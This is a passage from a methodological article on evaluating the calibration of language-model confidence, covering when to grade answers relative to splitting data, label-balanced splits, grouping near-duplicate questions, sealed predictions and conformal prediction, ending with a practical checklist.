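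An evaluator choosing between two rules can use the Brier identity to correct the measured difference between them. The evaluator calculates the shift for each answer in a random sample of human-labelled answers, then subtracts the average shift from the difference measured on all the answers. In the pilot, where every answer in the comparison had a human label, the corrected difference is −0.239 − (−0.342), or +0.103. Labels are most informative for the answers on which the rules disagree most. If the sample over-represents those answers, it needs weights, as an audit of accuracy does.

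Repeating the analysis with a second grader takes much less work than collecting human labels. If the ranking of methods changes, the result depends on the grader, and human labels are needed to settle it. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because graders that use the same references can make the same errors. On the 144 answers in the repeat, all eight existing graders, from exact match to LLM judges, ranked a calibrated rule above stated confidence, while human labels favoured stated confidence. All eight relied on the same references, so a useful second grader needs a different source of information, such as retrieved facts.

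The second grader doesn't have to label everything if the first one can identify its own doubtful verdicts. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained their mathematics correctly. Small models graded each conversation and stated their confidence, which was lower where human graders had disagreed. Passing Claude Haiku 4.5's less confident verdicts to Claude Opus 4.6 cost 76% less than using Opus alone, and gave a kappa of 0.802 with human labels, compared with 0.819 for Opus. The method didn't work for a small Gemini model that reported almost the same confidence every time. Even when it works, this method will miss any wrong label that the first grader is sure about.

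## Why answers are graded and labels frozen before the data are split

A calibrator needs one set of labelled answers for fitting and another for testing. A sensible way to produce them is to grade everything first and split afterwards:

1. Develop the grader on questions that won't be part of the evaluation.
2. Freeze it, including its prompt, model version, cut-offs and rule for answers it can't grade.
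3. Collect the model's responses and confidences.
4. Grade every response in one pass, in random order, without showing the grader the confidence or the split.
5. Store the labels and leave them alone.
6. Split the questions at random into a calibration split and a test split.
7. Fit and choose the calibrator on the calibration split.
8. Measure the result on the test split once.

If the model states its confidence in the same text as its answer, the evaluator has to remove the confidence before grading. A judge that reads "I'm 95% sure" may be more willing to accept the answer, which would make the confidence look more informative than it is. Answers are graded in random order because a judge's behaviour may drift during a long run, and shuffling spreads the drift over both splits.

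Published studies differ in whether they grade answers before or after splitting the data. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) had a model write four answers to each TriviaQA question, labelled the answers by word overlap with the references, and then split the data at random, 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) split first, setting aside 10,000 items from each pool for its main test before any of the models had answered them. The main test excluded twelve items that the researchers had already run while trying out their code and prompts.

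Grading first is therefore a rule of practice, not a requirement of statistics. Whether it helps depends on how the grader works.

### When the order makes no difference

Suppose the grader is fixed and looks at one answer at a time:

label = g(question, reference answer, response)

This function doesn't take the split as an input, so an answer gets the same label whether it is graded before or after the split. With exact match and the same random split, both orders produce identical data. An LLM judge may label a few answers differently on a second run, but if the judge itself hasn't changed, neither order favours one kind of error.

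### When the order matters

The two splits can end up with different graders. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct and it gives them all a confidence of 0.90. The evaluator grades the calibration split with a judge that accepts 98% of correct answers. Before the test split is graded, the provider updates the judge, which now accepts only 86% of correct answers. If neither version accepts wrong answers, the calibrator lowers 0.90 to 0.88, but the measured accuracy on the test split is 77%. The model looks overconfident by 11 points only because the judge changed.

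Grading both splits in one pass prevents this, if the judge stays the same throughout. Feng and colleagues checked for changes by saving the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's configuration, with every response from their DeepSeek judge. All the fingerprints in their main study were identical. Using one judge needn't be expensive. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to label the reasoning steps and final answers in all its training and test sets for about $746.

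An evaluator can also change the grader after seeing the results. For example, exact match might accept 60 of 100 answers in each split. The evaluator reads the 40 rejected test answers, finds 12 that are correct and adds the missing names to the alias lists. Test accuracy is now 72%, but the calibrator was fitted to labels that mark only 60% of answers correct, so calibrated confidence looks 12 points too low. Regrading both splits with the longer lists removes most of this mismatch. The lists would still fit the test answers better, because the evaluator wrote them while reading those answers, and only fresh test questions would fix that completely.

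Some graders label an answer by its rank among the others. Suppose a judge scores 200 answers and the grader accepts the best 70%. The answer ranked 138th passes if the evaluator grades all 200 together. If the evaluator instead split them into calibration and test halves and graded each half separately, the same answer would fail if it ranked 71st in its half. Grading all the answers together makes the labels consistent, but each test label then depends partly on the calibration answers. A fixed cut-off, chosen on development answers, avoids both problems.

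Frozen labels still need to be checked against the raw responses. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found that an early version of their software had marked responses as gradable even when the model ran out of space before answering. They now recompute every label from the raw response at analysis time and print a warning if it disagrees with the saved field. This check requires the saved responses and the grader's code as well as the saved labels.

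### What grading first does not prevent

If an evaluator tunes the grader on all the answers, those later assigned to the test split have already influenced the result. Suppose ten graders all agree with people 90% of the time, and the evaluator compares them on 200 human-labelled answers. Chance moves each measured rate by about 2 points. The highest-scoring grader will appear about 3 points better than it is if the graders' errors are independent, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same answers. Choosing the grader that makes the calibrated confidence look best is worse, because the evaluator is then selecting directly for the result.

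Haas and colleagues revised their judge's prompt after studying responses to the benchmark's own questions. That is a reasonable way to improve a benchmark, but the judge's accuracy on those responses would overstate its accuracy on new ones.

Keeping part of the data for development solves this. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested whether LLMs mark psychology essays as lecturers do. They tried 27 versions of the marking prompt with each of three models on 153 essays and kept the other 608 for the results. For a benchmark of how tutors respond to pressure from students, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, refined the grading rubric on a development split and took their headline figures from a separate test split.

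The rule to test only once is hard to follow when the first result is disappointing. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a plan to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state better confidence. The plan allowed training only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. That removed 893 of the 2,000 training questions, including almost all the examples of low confidence, and the AUROC on 1,000 held-out questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then dropped the filter, trained again and got 0.774 on the same 1,000 questions. The improvement is far too large to be luck, and the restored low-confidence examples are an obvious reason for it. But Cacioli chose the change after seeing the first result, and so calls the second one exploratory and in need of replication.

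### Answers left out

Every evaluation has some responses that the grader can't label. If the evaluator leaves them out of one split and counts them as incorrect in the other, the first split will show higher accuracy even if the model did equally well on both.

Even a single rule can distort a comparison if the models fail to answer at different rates. Cacioli also tested the trained model on 498 MMLU questions, along with a control model trained on the same answers but with the confidence values shuffled. The control's accuracy of 56.1% must refer only to the responses that the program could parse, because it could parse just 66 of them. The last column shows what happens if all the other responses count as incorrect:

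| Model | Responses parsed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all 498 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 498 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Trained | 470 | 77.4% | 73% |
| Control | 66 | 56.1% | 7% |

The control is about as good as the original model by the first measure, but by the second it almost never gives a usable correct answer. Cacioli acknowledges that too few responses were parsed for a fully controlled comparison.

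Gulati and Wunder account for their exclusions more fully than most. They list the number for each model, dataset and split, and what the error rate would have been otherwise. Their largest exclusion was on the MATH test set, where Llama 3.1 8B ran out of space on 534 of 5,000 problems. Without those responses its error rate was 49.4%, and counting them as wrong would have made it 54.8%. Here are the total exclusions in four studies:

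| Study | Left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder | 1,682 of 63,876 responses | 1,676 cut off before an answer, 6 unreadable references |
| Corsi and colleagues | 173 of 934 assignments | 172 too short to compare with essays, 1 technical error |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | 7 of 4,536 test responses | Parsing failures |
| Cacioli | 524 of 17,944 TriviaQA questions | Already used in an earlier study |

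Excluding questions because of an earlier study, or essays because of their length, is safest because it doesn't depend on how the model did. Dropping responses that were cut off at the output limit is riskier, since they are often answers to the hard problems.

### Splits balanced by label

Once every answer has a label, an evaluator can stratify by label, which means splitting the data so that both parts have the same share of correct answers. This can hide an error that the test is supposed to measure.

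Take 200 answers, of which 140 are correct, and divide them into two halves at random. The accuracies of the two halves will usually differ. The standard deviation of the difference is

√[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/100 + 1/100) × 200/199] ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points. The last factor is there because the halves come from the same 200 answers, so a correct answer in one is missing from the other.

Suppose a calibrator ignores the model's confidence and always outputs the accuracy on the calibration half. If a random split puts 73 correct answers among the 100 in that half and 67 among the 100 in the test half, the calibrator outputs 0.73 and its expected calibration error on the test half is 0.06. If the evaluator instead balances the halves by label, each has 70 correct answers, so the calibrator outputs 0.70 and its error is 0.

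The zero comes from how the evaluator split the answers, and any 200 answers split that way would produce it. The 70% is only an estimate of how often the model is right on questions like these, with a standard error of 3.2 points. A balanced split hides that uncertainty because it gives the test half the same accuracy as the calibration half. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also benefit, since both set the average confidence to roughly the accuracy of the calibration half.

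There is still a good case for balancing when data are scarce. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples on mathematics benchmarks, far below the 1,000 or so that scikit-learn's guide recommends. But if a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers will include no wrong ones about 8% of the time. Isotonic regression would then turn every confidence into 1. An evaluator also can't compute an AUROC on a test split that has no wrong answers.

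Corsi and colleagues divided their essays at random within each university, and all five third-class essays from Cambridge landed in the test split. With 27 of the 133 Cambridge essays in the calibration split, this had about a one-in-three chance of happening. It left them with no third-class Cambridge essays for choosing prompts or fitting corrections.

Stratifying a split makes less difference in a larger dataset, because a random split is likely to be closer to balanced already. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) used stratified sampling to put 10% of 4,562 student responses in a calibration split that would match the test split. A random split would typically have left a gap of about 2.4 percentage points between the two splits' shares of correct answers.

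The best compromise is usually to balance the splits on properties known before grading, such as the benchmark, subject or question type. This removes much of the chance difference between splits without using the labels. If the splits are so small that they have to be balanced by label, the evaluator can still compare methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, but any reported calibration error needs a warning that the balancing may have affected it.

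Balancing in this sense keeps the model's real accuracy in both splits. Some researchers instead repeat the rarer kind of answer until half the examples are correct. A calibrator fitted to such data will give probabilities of correctness that are much too low for a model that is usually right. Gulati and Wunder did this when training their error detector, so they reported no ECE or Brier score for it.

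### Keeping related questions together

A random split should assign whole questions, not individual responses. Suppose an evaluator collects four responses to each question and assigns each response independently, with an 80% chance of going to calibration and a 20% chance of going to testing. About 59% of questions will then have responses in both splits (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴).

Responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, the model got all ten right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%. The label of one response therefore strongly predicts the labels of the others. Detommaso and colleagues avoid this dependence by keeping only the highest-scoring of four answers to each question.

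When the same questions appear in the training and test splits, the harm depends on the calibrator's inputs. A calibrator given only a confidence score, such as 0.8, can't identify the question, so it has little to memorise. If it is also given the question or the model's internal activations, it can memorise which questions the model gets wrong and score misleadingly well on the test split.

Different questions can also be nearly the same. In SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about regional transport codes in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. A random half of SimpleQA would contain about 60 of the municipality questions. If a model gets most of them wrong, a calibrator that uses the question text could learn from that half to assign low confidence to answers about Colombian towns. This would improve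 its score on the other half but would be useless almost anywhere else. The effect on the overall score would be small because the 119 questions are only 2.7% of the benchmark, but a benchmark built from templates could consist entirely of such groups.

Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates in three steps. First, they kept one question per source page, which cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 3,095. They then compared the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and dropped questions whose similarity to another was above 0.77. Finally, they compared the questions' wording and reviewed every pair above a lower threshold by hand, which left 2,664. An evaluator who wants to keep all the questions can use the same steps to group similar ones and put each group entirely on one side of the split.

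Kasneci and Kasneci knew in advance which dialogues belonged together because they had built the benchmark from 360 misconceptions, with nine dialogues for each. The nine dialogues vary the student's confidence and the kind of pressure. They kept all nine in the same split to avoid what they call "near-duplicate leakage", and assigned 108 misconceptions to development and 252 to the test.

How to group the data for splitting depends on what the result should show. Corsi and colleagues split their data by essay, although the 761 essays answer only 87 different assignments. That is a fair test for a university that will mark new essays on familiar assignments. A split by assignment would be a better guide for entirely new assignments.

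Grouping also affects the error margins. Labels for responses to the same question are correlated, like the votes of similar judges, so the formula for effective votes applies to them too. With four responses to each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.8 between their labels, the 400 labels provide as much information as about 118 independent ones. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues calculated the intervals in their confidence experiments by resampling whole questions.

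Duplicates can also end up on both sides of a split made during training. Gulati and Wunder copied examples of the rarer class before their software held out part of the training data to decide when to stop training, so the same example could be in both the held-out part and the rest. Their final test set was unaffected.

### Sealing the predictions first

An evaluator can split the data by question first, grade only the calibration split, fit the calibrator, and save its predictions for the test split before having the test answers labelled. No choice made during these steps can depend on the test labels, because they don't exist yet. Feng and colleagues followed this order in their pilot.

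This is a stronger safeguard than grading first, which relies on everyone not looking at labels that are already saved. It suits human labelling especially well, since people may be slow and expensive, and the fitting can go ahead while they work. To prove that nothing has changed, the evaluator can publish a *hash* of the predictions, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. In their later comparison of graders, Feng and colleagues sealed their analysis code this way before labelling began.

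The disadvantage is that the two splits get their labels at different times. This is harmless if the grader is a set of rules or a downloaded model, but a model behind an online service may change in between. To check for this, the evaluator can regrade a sample of the calibration answers along with the test answers. If many more labels differ than normally would between two runs of the same judge, the judge has probably changed and both splits need grading again.

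### What conformal prediction requires

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers instead of one, and uses a calibration split to guarantee that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model will need larger sets.

*Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to essay marking. For each essay in the calibration split, the method calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct mark. It then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new essay, it returns every mark whose score is below the threshold.

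Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and the threshold is the 90th lowest. If the new essay is the same kind as the calibration essays, the score of its correct mark is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set includes the correct mark.

The calibration and test examples must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however the examples are reordered (Vellore and Jha, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*). A random split of one pool of questions meets this condition, but a benchmark's official training and test sets may not. On the official MATH sets, Gulati and Wunder measured an error rate of 31% for Llama 3.1 8B on the training problems and 49% on the test problems. With a random split of the same responses, even a 3-point gap would have been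 surprising.

Removing calibration questions that the model got wrong also breaks the condition, and Vellore and Jha never do it. Suppose the model gets 20% of questions wrong and these have the highest scores. If they are removed from calibration, the threshold covers 90% of the other 80%, so the sets contain the correct answer only 72% of the time.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) builds its sets from several sampled free-form answers to each question. It keeps a question in the calibration split even when none of the samples is acceptable, because dropping such questions, though tempting, would change the distribution. If more than 10% of questions have no acceptable sample, no choice among the samples can include an acceptable answer for 90% of questions, and dropping those questions would hide this limit.

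Strictly speaking, balancing the splits by label also breaks exchangeability, because swapping a correct calibration answer with an incorrect test answer would produce a split that balancing rules out. The effect on the guarantee is probably small. Splitting by response is a subtler mistake, because the guarantee still holds on the test split but applies to further responses to the same questions, not to new questions.

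The 90% is also an average over questions, so coverage could be 99% on easy ones and 60% on hard ones. Vellore and Jha describe a variant with a separate threshold for each class, which gives a guarantee for every class. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the method to put a margin around an LLM judge's ratings, and the same condition applies. In every version, the labels define what is correct, so if a reference answer is wrong, the set counts as a success when it includes that wrong answer.

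### A checklist

Before grading:

- Remove every question used to develop the grader from the evaluation.
- Save the grader's code, prompt, model version and cut-offs.
- Write down what will happen to refusals, cut-off responses and missing verdicts.

While grading and splitting:

- Shuffle the responses and hide the confidence from the grader.
- Record the judge's version or fingerprint with every label.
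- Group repeated responses, paraphrases and near-duplicates, and assign whole groups at random.
- Balance only on things known before grading, or state that the split used the labels.

While fitting and testing:

- Do all fitting, filtering, oversampling and choosing between methods on the calibration split.
- Save the test predictions before calculating any test result.
- Report exclusions separately for each split, with the result if they counted as incorrect.
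- Calculate intervals by resampling groups of related questions, not single responses.
- Label any analysis added after the first test result as exploratory, and repeat it on new questions if it matters.
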